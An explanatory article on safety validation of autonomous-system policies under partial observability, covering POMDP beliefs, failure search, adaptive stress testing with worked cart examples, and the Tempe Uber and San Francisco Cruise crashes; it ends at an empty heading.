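# Safety validation of policies under partial observability: searching for failures before deployment

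## What does it mean to validate a policy that cannot see the full state?

Safety validation means finding out, before a system is deployed, whether it will behave safely in the conditions it will face. Engineers validate aircraft collision avoidance systems, self-driving cars and mobile robots, and they do much of this work in simulation because dangerous situations are rare in ordinary operation and risky to stage on purpose. These systems choose their actions from sensor readings, radio messages or camera images, which never convey the whole situation. This is called partial observability. For example, a car's cameras do not show a child behind a parked van, and a collision avoidance system's surveillance equipment measures another aircraft's position with some error.

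Some failures arise from partial observability alone. The JuliaCon talk *Algorithms for Validation of Dynamical Systems* (2025) gives a small example in which two aircraft are on a collision course and a controller tries to keep them apart. A series of observation errors can lead the controller to make one bad decision after another until the aircraft collide, even if no part of either aircraft breaks.

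There are two general accounts of the field. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2021) covers systems in which software and physical machinery interact over time. *Algorithms for Validation* (MIT Press, 2026) is a textbook by Mykel Kochenderfer, Sydney Katz, Anthony Corso and Robert Moss. The publisher has announced the printed book for about 10 November 2026, and a free PDF has circulated since at least July 2025. Three of the book's four authors co-wrote the survey, so much of the field's common vocabulary comes from one group at Stanford.

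### Policies, observations and beliefs

A policy is the rule that turns what a system has observed so far into its next action. Some policies are learned through a training procedure that adjusts the weights of a neural network over many runs until the network's actions score well. Others are planned by an algorithm that uses an explicit model of the world to compute a good action for each situation, either in advance or while the system is running. Engineers also write policies by hand.

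A policy acts on input from sensors, often through a tracker, which is software that combines successive readings to estimate where an object is and how it is moving. If the tracker in a self-driving car loses track of a pedestrian for a second, the car may hit her even though the policy responded correctly to its input. Testers therefore treat the policy and its sensors, trackers and memory as one unit, called the system under test.

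The state is a complete description of everything relevant to the task at one moment. The hidden state is the part that the policy cannot observe directly. An observation is the sensor data from one step, and the history is the record of all actions and observations so far. Under partial observability, a policy maps histories to actions, so it responds the same way to two situations with the same history, even if one is harmless and the other is not.

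The standard mathematical model of acting on incomplete observations is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Karl Johan Åström described the general framework in 1965, and Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, brought techniques for it from operations research into artificial intelligence. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the present state came about. Kraske, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations*, define a POMDP by eight components:

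- a set of states S, a set of actions A and a set of observations O;
- a transition function T(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′;
- an observation function Z(o | a, s′), the probability of receiving observation o after action a has led to s′;
- a reward function R, which scores actions taken in states, and a discount factor γ, which makes later rewards count for less;
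- an initial belief b₀.

A belief is a probability distribution over the possible true states, given everything observed so far. After each action a and observation o, Bayes' rule turns the old belief b into a new one:

b′(s′) ∝ Z(o | a, s′) · Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) · b(s)

The sum on the right applies the transition function to the old belief, which gives the probability of each state s′ before the new reading. The factor Z then weights each state by how probable the reading would be if that state were the true one. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the last step is to rescale the results to add up to 1.

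The belief is useful because it can replace the history. Boutilier and Poole, in *Computing Optimal Policies for Partially Observable Decision Processes using Compact Representations*, note that algorithms working on beliefs can construct optimal policies without considering past history explicitly, though they require a lot of computation. The problem itself is hard. Finding the best policy is NP-hard when the number of steps is finite, as Kraske and colleagues recall, and undecidable in the worst case, meaning no algorithm can solve every instance.

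Real policies are therefore approximations. Some designers compute the policy as if the system could see the full state. Others use a finite-state controller, which has a finite number of memory states and moves between them in response to observations. Kraske and colleagues cite ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, whose designers computed its policy from an approximate observation function. They argue that such a policy needs validation across the range of sensor behaviour it may encounter in service, because its calculated optimality holds only for the sensor its designers assumed.

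### A cart at a crossing

For example, a cart approaches a crossing where a person may be standing, and its sensor takes three readings before the cart must brake or drive on. The probability that a person is there is 0.2. Each reading detects a person who is there with probability 0.9 and gives a false alarm with probability 0.1 if nobody is there. The person does not come or go during the three readings, and the errors in the readings are independent given the true state. The policy is to brake if the belief that a person is there is at least 0.5 after the third reading.

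The hidden state is either "person" or "nobody" and does not change, so the transition step leaves the belief as it was, and the update only weights the belief by Z and rescales it. If the first look reports a detection, the weight for "person" is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 and the weight for "nobody" is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. Rescaling gives a belief in a person of 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08) ≈ 0.69. If the first look reports nothing, the weights are 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 and 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, and the belief falls to 0.02 / 0.74 ≈ 0.027.

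The full calculation is quicker in odds, the ratio of the probability of "person" to that of "nobody". The odds start at 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. A detection multiplies them by 0.9 / 0.1 = 9, and a look without a detection divides them by 9. The order of the looks makes no difference, and four final beliefs are possible:

| Detections in three looks | Odds of a person | Belief | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
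| 3 | 182 | 0.995 | brake |
| 2 | 2.25 | 0.69 | brake |
| 1 | 0.028 | 0.027 | drive on |
| 0 | 0.0003 | 0.0003 | drive on |

The policy thus brakes when at least two of the three looks give a detection. A finite-state controller that counts looks and detections, without using probabilities, behaves identically. Replacing the threshold of 0.5 with any other value above 0.027 and up to 0.69 also leaves the behaviour unchanged. A tester who sees only the cart's inputs and outputs could not tell these designs apart.

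### The test set-up

The environment is everything outside the system under test, such as the road, the weather, other drivers and pedestrians. At each step, a simulator computes how the environment changes and what the sensors detect, and the system responds as it would in service. A disturbance is anything random in the simulation that the tester can choose instead of leaving to chance. In a blog post for the Stanford AI Lab, Anthony Corso, the survey's first author, mentions sensor noise, the behaviour of other agents and environmental conditions such as weather. Researchers call the algorithm that chooses the disturbances an adversary.

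Corso and colleagues hold the system and the environment fixed, so only the disturbances can vary between runs. A function f then maps each sequence of disturbances x = (x₁, …, xₙ) to a sequence of states s = f(x). The adversary can choose any sequence, but each has a probability p(x) of arising in the real operating environment. Experts can specify the distribution p, called the disturbance model, from what they know of the equipment, or fit it to recorded data.

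For the cart, the probabilities in the example already are the disturbance model. Each run depends on four yes-or-no outcomes (whether a person is there and whether each of the three looks reports one), so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible runs. The run with an empty crossing, a false alarm at the first look and no detection at the other two has probability 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.065, and in it the cart correctly drives on. A tester can list 16 runs by hand, but twenty looks would give about two million, and each further look doubles the number. In a driving simulator, the disturbances are continuous and a run can last hundreds of steps, so the tester cannot list every run and has to search or sample.

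### Specifications, and the margin by which a run meets them

Before a tester can look for failures, someone has to say exactly what counts as one. A specification is a precise statement of what must never happen, or must happen, in a run. Engineers can write it in ordinary language, but they often prefer a temporal logic, a formal language for statements about how quantities develop over time, because a computer can then check any run against it without ambiguity. Corso and colleagues give an example from aviation. With h for the horizontal and v for the vertical separation of two aircraft, in feet, the specification is

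□ ¬(h < 500 ∧ v < 100)

The square stands for "always", ¬ for "not" and ∧ for "and". Two aircraft must never be within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same moment. Being that close in only one direction is allowed. A violation is a near mid-air collision, a standard safety event in testing collision avoidance systems.

A pass-or-fail result gives a search little guidance, because nearly every run of a mature system passes. Temporal logic offers a finer measure called robustness, which is the margin by which a run satisfies the specification. In the aviation example, robustness is calculated by taking the larger of h − 500 and v − 100 at each moment, then finding the smallest of these values over the whole run. The larger value is used because the aircraft need enough separation in only one direction. If they are 300 feet apart horizontally and 160 feet apart vertically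 at the worst moment, the two differences are −200 and 60, so the run's robustness is 60. If the vertical separation were 80 feet instead, the robustness would be −20, and a negative value means a violation. An adversary that lowers the robustness is getting closer to a failure, even if every run so far has been safe.

Robustness is harder to minimise because its slope can change abruptly where a different term becomes the largest or smallest. Quantities with large numerical values can also dominate it. In the example, 60 feet of vertical margin count for as much as 60 feet of horizontal margin, although two jets flying towards each other cover that horizontal distance in a small fraction of a second. Testers can rescale the quantities if they know in advance the range over which each varies. Many use a simpler measure instead, such as the miss distance, which is the separation at closest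 approach.

The cart's specification is that it must never drive on while a person is at the crossing, and each run either satisfies this or violates it. For runs in which a person is there, a tester could construct a margin by subtracting 0.5 from the cart's final belief, which gives 0.19 after two detections and −0.47 after one. But the tester would have to read the belief from the cart's memory, which the maker may not allow.

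A cart that brakes at every crossing satisfies the specification but is useless. Designers therefore also require that something good happen, for instance that a vehicle come within 10 feet of its goal at some point in the next 100 seconds. Because of the time limit, a single 100-second run can refute this requirement, whereas no finite run could refute the claim that the vehicle will eventually arrive. Corso and colleagues concentrate on safety properties, which forbid a bad event, because one counterexample is enough to show a violation.

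### Three tasks

We write ψ for the specification and f(x) ∉ ψ when the run produced by the disturbance sequence x violates it. Such a sequence is a failure path. Testers pursue three different goals.

Falsification is the search for any failure path at all:

find x such that f(x) ∉ ψ

Most-likely failure analysis is the search for the failure path with the highest probability under the disturbance model:

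maximise p(x) subject to f(x) ∉ ψ

Failure probability estimation is the attempt to calculate how often a run drawn at random from the disturbance model violates the specification:

P(fail) = E[ 1{f(x) ∉ ψ} ]

Here 1{…} is 1 if a run fails and 0 otherwise, and E is the average over runs drawn from p. When there are finitely many possible runs, as with the cart, P(fail) is the sum of the probabilities of all failure paths.

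Falsification is the easiest of the three to set up because it needs no disturbance model, but for a policy that depends on noisy sensors, this is also its limitation. If the tester can set the sensor errors freely, a failure can nearly always be found. For example, if a person is at the crossing and all three looks miss, the cart drives on. No rule for combining the looks can prevent this unless it brakes when nothing has been detected. Knowing that a failure path exists therefore tells an engineer little, and it matters more how probable that path is. Falsification is more informative when the tester confines the disturbances to plausible values, or when the system fails without any sensor error. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* also criticizes the common falsification methods for usually covering only a limited part of the space of failures.

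The most likely failure is more useful to a designer, since it is the one to repair first. But its probability is not the system's total probability of failure. A system may have only one fairly likely failure path, or a million unlikely ones that together do far more harm. A regulator deciding whether to accept a system needs the total, and Corso and colleagues consider estimating it important for acceptance and certification. For many physical systems, designers cannot eliminate every failure, so the question is whether failures are rare enough.

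### Validation, verification and access to the system

Systems engineers distinguish verification, which means proving that a system meets its stated requirements, from validation, which means making sure that it fulfils its purpose in the environment where it will operate. A cart might meet every written requirement and still be unsafe because the requirements omit people in wheelchairs, and only validation could reveal this.

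Work on autonomous systems uses the words somewhat differently. Formal verification means a mathematical proof that every run of a model satisfies the specification, or that runs satisfy it with a stated probability, while validation usually means testing in simulation. Even the same authors do not always separate the two. Corso and colleagues leave formal verification out of their survey, but the textbook, as Penguin Random House describes it, treats both sampling-based testing and formal methods as validation.

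The choice of method depends largely on what the tester knows about the system's internals. White-box methods, such as formal verification, use this knowledge. Formal verification can prove that a system has no failures, which testing cannot do when there are too many possible runs to try them all. But a proof has to account for every possible execution, which takes a great deal of computation for large systems. Corso and colleagues wrote in 2021 that verification tools could handle small neural networks, but that networks with millions or billions of parameters were generally too large for them.

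Black-box testing uses only the inputs and outputs of the system. It applies to almost anything that runs in a simulator, including a large neural network or a competitor's product. If it finds no failures, more runs increase confidence in the system but do not prove that it cannot fail. A tester who has the complete weights of a large network may still choose to treat it as a black box, because the weights do not help.

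A proof also depends on a model. In *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees*, Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff (2026) note that a property verified on a model carries over to the real system only if the model accounts for every deviation between the two. For a policy under partial observability, the model has to describe the sensors as well as the physical motion, and the sensors are often harder to model. Kraske and colleagues note that it is hard to state precisely how well calibrated a perception system is, and a camera's calibration also drifts in use. Testing in simulation has the same weakness because the simulator also relies on a model of the sensors.

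### What the tester cannot see

Like the policy, the tester often can't see the true state. The simulator must keep track of that state to run, including whether a person is standing at the crossing, but the tester may have no access to it. The Stanford AI Lab post gives logistical and privacy reasons for this. An outside body may be testing a company's product in the company's own simulator, and the company may not want to reveal how either one works.

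Software for these tests has to handle both cases. AdaStress, a testing package whose documentation JuliaHub hosts, distinguishes gray-box simulations, which let the tester sample the random variables directly and pass the values back to the simulation, from black-box simulations, which hide those variables. In a black-box simulation, the tester controls only the random seed, the number from which a computer generates pseudorandom values. The same seed reproduces the same values, so the tester can replay a run exactly or change it from a chosen step onwards without learning what the values were. *Adaptive Stress Testing*, a paper by Ritchie Lee and colleagues, accordingly gives separate formulations of the search for failures for simulators with fully observable state and those without it.

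Even a tester with full access to the simulated world also needs to know what the policy remembers. Suppose that a person is at the crossing and the cart has taken two looks. If it detected the person in exactly one of them, it will brake if it detects the person again on the third look and drive on if it doesn't. If it detected the person in neither, it will drive on whatever the third look shows. A tester who sees only where the cart and the person are can't tell these situations apart, yet an error at the third look changes what the cart does only in the first.

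The tester can work around this by keeping a record of the disturbances chosen so far. For the cart, the record contains the result of every look, so the tester can count the detections. With a black-box simulator, the record may contain only seeds, and then the tester, like the policy, has to choose the next step from a history instead of a state.

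## How does not seeing the full state lead a policy into failure?

A simulator holds the true state, so developers often test a policy by feeding it that state. They then don't have to simulate a camera or a lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light), and they can check whether the policy decides sensibly when it knows the true state. The cart at the crossing never fails such a test, because it brakes whenever it knows a person is there.

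The result changes when the cart relies on its own sensor, even though the braking rule is the same in both tests. When a person is present, the cart drives on if at most one of the three looks detects them. The probability of exactly one detection is 3 × 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.027, and the probability of none is 0.1³ = 0.001, so the cart fails with probability 0.028.

Part of the reason is that an estimate can do things the true state never does. A tracked pedestrian can vanish for half a second, jump a metre sideways or turn into a bicycle, and a policy developed on true states has never encountered this. The policy's actions also affect what its sensors can detect next, so an early error can spoil later observations. Suppose a car with a camera that records ten frames a second is 50 metres from a cyclist and approaching at 10 metres per second. If it fails to detect her and keeps its speed, it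 gets about 50 frames before it reaches her. If it detects her at once and slows to 5 metres per second, it gets about 100. The early miss therefore halves the number of frames the car has to correct its error. Tests on recorded video don't capture this effect, because the recording stays the same whatever the policy does.

### How an estimate goes wrong

A tracker can usually handle one missed detection by assuming that the object continues as before. After several misses in a row, it has to delete the object, or its track list would fill up with objects that left long ago. Suppose it deletes an object after five frames without a detection, which is half a second at ten frames a second. If a pedestrian in dark clothes goes undetected for 0.6 seconds while walking through a shadow, the tracker drops her from its list and the car may speed up towards her. The aircraft in the JuliaCon example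 collide because of a similar series of errors.

Two different states can also produce the same observation, in which case a more accurate sensor of the same kind doesn't help. For example, a hotel's third and fourth floors may look identical to a delivery robot's lidar even though one corridor ends in an open staircase, because the stairs are below the laser beam. A policy that uses only the current reading has to act the same way on both floors, so the robot either falls down the stairs on one or stops short of the last rooms on the other. A policy that also used a record of which lift button the robot pressed could distinguish the floors.

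An estimate can also lag behind a fast change, because trackers smooth their measurements to suppress noise. For example, a tracker might update its estimate of a person's speed ten times a second, each time moving it a fifth of the way towards the latest measurement. If someone standing at the kerb sets off at 2 metres per second, the estimate after half a second is 2 × (1 − 0.8⁵) ≈ 1.34 metres per second. A prediction of where she will be two seconds later is then about 1.3 metres short, which can be enough to place her beside the car's path instead of in it. Less smoothing would reduce the lag but make the estimate noisier.

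Finally, the policy's memory may be too short, or something may reset it. If a neural network receives only the last two seconds of video, a child who walked behind a parked van three seconds ago doesn't appear in its input, which looks the same as it would if the street were empty. A reset can happen when software restarts after a fault, or when a tracker opens a new record for an object it was already following. The new record contains the object's current position but not its past ones, so the tracker can't use them to work out where the object is heading.

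### Errors that come together

The cart's filter updates its odds correctly only if the sensor's errors are independent given the true state. Real sensor errors often share a cause that persists from one frame to the next, such as low sun, dirt on the lens or an object blocking the view.

Suppose now that 5% of the people at the crossing stand behind something that hides them during all three looks. To keep the average the same, let each look detect the others with probability 0.947. A single look still detects a person with probability 0.95 × 0.947 ≈ 0.90, so a test on individual frames would give the same score as before. The cart's chance of failure doubles:

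| With a person present | Independent misses | 5% hidden throughout |
|---|---|---|
| A given look detects the person | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| No detection in three looks | 0.001 | 0.050 |
| Exactly one detection | 0.027 | 0.008 |
| The cart drives on | 0.028 | 0.058 |

Almost all of the new failures come from the hidden people. More looks would remove most of the failures in the middle column. With twenty independent looks and the same threshold, the cart would drive on with a person present only about 7 times in a million. But if 5% of people stay hidden throughout, that rate can't fall below 5%, however many looks the cart takes.

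The filter also becomes overconfident. After three misses, its belief that a person is there is 0.0003, but the correct value, accounting for hidden people, is about 0.017, roughly fifty times as high. With a threshold of 0.5 this makes no difference, since the cart drives on either way. But if a designer wanted the cart to slow down whenever the belief exceeded 0.01, the cart would fail to do so in the cases where slowing down might help.

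A detection rate of 90% per look is compatible with any failure probability from 0 to 0.15. Over three looks, the sensor misses a person 0.3 times on average. If no two misses fall in the same run, the sensor misses 30% of people once each, and the cart brakes for everybody. If misses always come in pairs, it misses 15% of people twice, and the cart doesn't brake for any of them. Per-frame accuracy therefore doesn't determine the safety of the closed loop, in which the policy, its sensors and its surroundings affect one another, so a tester also needs to know how the errors are distributed over a run.

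### Planning as if the state will soon be known

A policy can fail under partial observability even if its belief is correct. Because exact planning for a POMDP is so hard, designers often use a shortcut called the QMDP approximation. They first solve the much easier problem in which the system always sees the full state. The solution gives a value Q(s, a) for taking action a in state s and then acting as well as possible with full knowledge of the state. While running, the system averages these values over its belief and chooses the action with the highest average:

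choose a to maximise Σₛ b(s) · Q(s, a)

The formula accounts for uncertainty about the present state, but each Q(s, a) is calculated as if the system will know the state from the next step onwards, whatever it does now. The planner therefore never gives up reward to gain information.

Suppose a car approaches a parked van, and the probability that a person is about to step out from behind it is 0.05. The car can slow down, which carries a penalty of 1 but lets it see past the van in time. If it keeps its speed, it must decide one step later, with no better view, whether to brake hard. The penalty is 100 for hitting a person, 10 for braking hard when nobody steps out, and 0 for the other outcomes.

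QMDP assigns keeping speed a penalty of 0 in both states, because a car that could observe the state at the next step would brake only if someone was there. Slowing down has a penalty of 1 in both states, so the car keeps its speed. One step later the state is still hidden, and the car's belief that someone is there is still 0.05. Driving on now has an expected penalty of 0.05 × 100 = 5, and braking hard has one of 0.95 × 10 = 9.5, so the car drives on and hits someone in one case out of twenty. A planner that accounted for what slowing down reveals would have slowed down, at a penalty of 1, and avoided these collisions.

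QMDP takes little compute and works well where good observations arrive whatever the system does. A test that gives the policy the true state can't expose its weakness. If the car's input already includes whether anyone is behind the van, slowing down to look gains nothing, so the QMDP policy and the best possible policy behave the same way.

### Tempe, March 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, obtained the car's data. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) contains a timeline of how the software classified her and where it expected her to go:

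| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the neighbouring lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternating between vehicle and other | alternating between the two |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the neighbouring lane |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
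| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

The software predicted an object's path from its past positions and from a goal that depended on its class. The goal of a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane was normally to travel along that lane. An object classed as "other" had no goal, and the software treated it as stationary. Whenever the class changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions. The sensors reported no fault and the car detected the pedestrian for more than five seconds, but the software never predicted that she would walk across the car's path.

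The system misjudged a hidden quantity, her motion across the road. A single position doesn't show motion, and each time the system changed her class, it discarded the earlier positions that would have shown it. Even at 3.9 and 2.5 seconds, when the class had stayed the same long enough for some history to build up, the software predicted movement along the lane because that was the goal it assigned to vehicles and bicycles.

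The car had time to stop. The NTSB puts it about 243 feet from the point of impact 3.9 seconds before the collision, and at that speed it needed roughly 140 feet to stop under the software's own braking limits (a deceleration of 7 m/s², built up at no more than 5 m/s³). The software did not recognise the danger until 1.2 seconds before impact, and it then suppressed braking for one second, a measure Uber had introduced against false alarms. The car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph. The NTSB named the distraction of the human operator, who was looking at her phone, as the probable cause, and listed Uber's inadequate safety risk assessment among the contributing factors.

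Uber later changed the software so that it kept an object's past positions when the object's classification changed. At the investigators' request, Uber ran the recorded sensor data through a version from September 2018. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber said the new version classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and would have started braking more than 4 seconds before it. Uber ran this test itself. The new version also contained other changes, so the result doesn't show how much keeping past positions contributed.

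A search over observation errors could have generated this case if the tester had let it set each object's class at every step. A few changes of class during a mid-block crossing would have been enough to trigger the fault. The system under test would also have had to include the tracker. Many simulators skip perception and give the planner finished tracks with some noise added to the positions, so each object keeps its class and its history.

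The tester would also have had to simulate a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk, and the NTSB found that Uber's design did not account for jaywalkers. Testers who share the designers' assumptions can easily omit the same case. The search method can also exclude it. Corso and colleagues describe searches that penalise disturbances for breaking domain rules, which helps make simulated road users obey traffic law. The crossing in Tempe was illegal, so such a penalty would have steered the search away from it.

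### San Francisco, October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later, it moved off again and dragged her some 20 feet. Cruise (2024) released a redacted analysis of the causes by Exponent, an engineering consultancy. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) merges Exponent's timelines with those in a law firm's report on Cruise's conduct.

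After a collision, Cruise's software chose between stopping immediately and pulling over, based partly on which side of the car was hit. It inferred the side from the object's tracked position just before contact. At that moment, the car's own body hid most of the pedestrian from the lidars that supplied the track, leaving only her raised leg in view. The track placed her beside the car, so the software registered a side impact and chose to pull over to the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, but a map error kept the software from accepting the spot as a place to stop.

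The software wrongly estimated a hidden quantity, the position of the person, who was in front of the car and then underneath it. Its classification of her had also become intermittent during the last two seconds, as in Tempe, but Exponent ruled this out as a cause of the second movement. The software responded the same way to a collision with an unknown object as to one with a pedestrian, so a perfect classifier would not have prevented this failure.

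The car had other evidence of where she was. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs from the impact until the final stop, and a front wheel spun as her body resisted the car's motion. The software treated the irregular wheel speeds only as a sign of a malfunction, and eventually stopped the car for that reason. Koopman describes the car's behaviour as consistent with "forgetting" a pedestrian who had just been struck a few feet away. He argues that, given this recent history, the car should have stayed still until a remote operator approved further movement.

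Exponent and Koopman disagree about whether the car could have avoided hitting her in the first place. Exponent calculated that the car would have had to request braking at least 0.78 seconds before impact, just as she landed in its lane. It sent the command only 0.25 seconds before impact. Exponent concluded that the collision may not have been avoidable, while Koopman argues from the same calculation that it was physically avoidable. Braking at 0.78 seconds would have left no time for the car to perceive her, so in practice it would have needed an earlier warning. Such a warning was available 4.8 seconds before impact, when the car's predicted paths for the pedestrian and the other vehicle were consistent with a collision between them, but the software checked those paths only for conflicts with the car's own route.

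Road testing was unlikely to reveal the fault in the collision software. In its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), Cruise estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur because of this fault once every 10 to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven a little over five million miles in total, in which one would expect between 0.05 and 0.5 such collisions. Cruise made the estimate after the crash, and the report doesn't include the calculation behind it.

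A search over observation errors could quite easily have set up the conditions for the second movement, which were a frontal impact with a person, one wrong tracked position at the moment of contact, and the map error. But a run usually ends at the first collision, because the policy has already violated the specification. To find the dragging, the tester would have had to let the simulation continue and add a requirement for what happens next, for instance that the car must not move while someone may be underneath it.

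The whole sequence is much harder for a search to reach. The simulator would have to model a body thrown from one vehicle in front of another, and the way the car blocks its own lidars at close range. The pedestrian had crossed against the signal and the other driver fled, so a penalty for unlawful behaviour would again have steered the search away from it. A tester might also have dismissed the sequence as too far-fetched. Koopman notes that Cruise staff used the phrase "insane hypothetical" when discussing whether the car could have tracked a pedestrian through such an impact. Afterwards, Cruise's engineers spent about three weeks on simulations and old driving data to find out when the fault could recur. They could have run similar simulations before the crash, but they would have needed a reason to look at what the car does after hitting someone.

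## How does a search find failures when the tester cannot see the state either?

A tester who runs a simulator at random will eventually find a failure. With a person at the crossing, the cart fails about once in 36 runs, so random runs would be enough. A mature aircraft or car may fail only once in many millions of runs, and then the tester needs an algorithm that uses the safe runs to decide where to search next. These algorithms differ in what they require from the simulator, and several require access to its state.

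### Three families of search

Black-box optimisation treats a whole sequence of disturbances as one point in a large space and looks for the point with the worst score. It only needs the simulator to return a number at the end of each run, such as the miss distance, so it works even when the state is hidden. Simulated annealing makes a random change to the sequence and keeps it if the score moves towards failure. It sometimes keeps a change that moves the score away from failure, so that it doesn't get stuck at a sequence that no small change improves. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the scores so far and uses it to choose the next sequence, which suits slow simulators. The size of the space limits these methods. A pedestrian simulation with six disturbances per step and 50 steps has 300 numbers to set at once, and a single score at the end doesn't show which of them mattered.

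Path planners, which come from robotics, build a tree of situations that leads from the start of a run towards a failure. The best known, the rapidly exploring random tree, picks a random target state, finds the closest state already in the tree, simulates a disturbance that leads from there towards the target, and adds the resulting state to the tree. This spreads the tests over many different situations and reuses the early parts of runs. But the algorithm needs access to the state and a measure of the distance between two states. *Adaptive Stress Testing* points out that it is unclear what measure to use when the state mixes variables of different types and scales. For instance, someone would have to decide how many metres of separation count as much as one lost track. A distance based on positions also ignores the policy's memory, so it can't distinguish a cart that has detected the person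 once from one that hasn't.

Reinforcement learning trains the adversary by trial and error to choose each disturbance from the current state. Long runs are less of a problem because the adversary learns a rule for choosing the next disturbance instead of a complete sequence. Many of these algorithms only need a simulator that can restart and advance one step at a time. However, Corso and colleagues warn that they may need a very large number of runs, and that their training procedures are complex and sometimes brittle. These algorithms also usually require the state. If the state is hidden, the adversary can use the history of the run instead, and adaptive stress testing is built on this idea.

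### The adversary's decision problem

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure. Ritchie Lee of NASA and his colleagues developed it for ACAS X, an aircraft collision avoidance system that they received as compiled software whose internal state they could not see. The learning agent is an adversary whose actions are disturbances, and the system under test is part of its environment.

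The easier case is the one in which the adversary can see the simulator's state s. At each step it chooses a disturbance x, and it receives a reward:

- R_E, a fixed bonus, if the run ends in a failure;
- −d, where d is the miss distance, if the run ends safely;
- log p(x | s), the logarithm of the disturbance's probability, at every other step.

The miss distance guides the adversary until it finds a failure, and then the logarithms take over. The probability of a path is the product of the probabilities of its disturbances, but reinforcement learning maximises a sum of rewards. Logarithms turn the product into a sum:

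log (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ) = log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ

A larger number always has a larger logarithm, so the failure path with the highest sum is also the most probable. This only works if every step counts in full, so the method doesn't discount later rewards.

The reward must also rank failures above safe runs. Safe runs consist mostly of ordinary disturbances, so they are more probable than failures, which usually require unusual ones. If the bonus is too small, the adversary gets the highest reward by choosing ordinary disturbances, and the search returns a safe run. For every pair of a safe run and a failure path, the bonus plus the safe run's miss distance must exceed the difference between their log-probabilities. This difference grows with the length of a run. If a failure needs a disturbance ten times less probable than usual at each of 100 steps, its log-probability is about 230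 lower than that of an ordinary run.

### The cart's most likely failure

Suppose a person is at the crossing, the bonus is 20, and the miss distance is the cart's final belief minus 0.5. The adversary chooses whether each look detects the person.

| Three looks | Probability of one such run | Sum of logs | Reward at the end | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 detections | 0.729 | −0.32 | −0.49 | −0.8 |
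| 2 detections, 1 miss | 0.081 | −2.51 | −0.19 | −2.7 |
| 1 detection, 2 misses | 0.009 | −4.71 | 20 | 15.3 |
| 3 misses | 0.001 | −6.91 | 20 | 13.1 |

The most likely failure is a run with one detection and two misses. Its probability is 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009, nine times that of a run with three misses. The detection can come at the first, second or third look, so three paths are equally likely and the search returns one of them. Without a bonus, the run with three detections would have the highest total and the search would return no failure. The bonus must be above 3.9 for the most likely failure to have the highest total, and above 6.1 for both kinds of failure to outrank every safe run.

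In the most likely failure, the sensor detects the person once and the policy disregards the detection, though a designer might have expected the worst case to be a sensor that detects nothing. Braking after any single detection would prevent this failure, but the cart would then brake at 27% of empty crossings instead of 3%.

The answer also depends on the disturbance model. *Adaptive Stress Testing* assumes that disturbances at different steps are independent given the state. If 5% of people stay hidden during all three looks, as in the earlier variant of the cart, three misses have a probability of 0.050, while a particular run with one detection has a probability of about 0.0025, which reverses the ranking. An adversary can discover this only if the simulator includes whatever hides the person. Choosing a hidden person would then lower the run's log-probability once, at the start (log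 0.05 ≈ −3.0), and the three misses that follow would not lower it further.

### Seeds in place of disturbances

When a black-box simulator hides both its state and its disturbances, the adversary can still choose the random seeds. A run then goes as follows:

1. The simulator returns to a fixed starting situation.
2. The adversary picks a seed.
3. The simulator puts the seed into its random number generator, draws this step's disturbances from the disturbance model and moves forward by one step.
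4. It reports the probability of the disturbances it drew, whether a failure has occurred, and the miss distance.
5. The adversary adds the seed to its list and picks the next one, until a failure occurs or the time is up.

Because seeds are repeatable, the list of seeds determines everything that has happened in the run, including the contents of the policy's memory, so the adversary can use the list to identify the current state. To return to an earlier state, it resets the simulator and replays the seeds that led to it.

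Suppose seed 4 produces a detection at the cart's first look and seed 9 then produces a miss at the second. The list [4, 9] identifies a situation in which the third look decides whether the cart brakes. The adversary learns from repeated trials that some continuations of [4, 9] end in failure, without needing access to the detection, the miss or the cart's belief.

This arrangement has only two requirements for the simulator. First, every random process in the simulation has to take its values from the seed. If two programs exchange messages in an order that varies from run to run, for example, the same list of seeds may lead to different states. Second, the simulator has to calculate the probability of each disturbance it draws.

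Seeds also restrict the adversary. Seeds 4 and 5 produce unrelated disturbances, so the adversary can't make a sensor error slightly larger by moving to the next seed. Drawing seeds uniformly produces each disturbance with its probability under the disturbance model, so it takes about a thousand seeds to find a one-in-a-thousand sensor error. A single seed sets everything random in a step, so the adversary can't keep a useful sensor error while changing what a pedestrian does in that step.

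### The tree search

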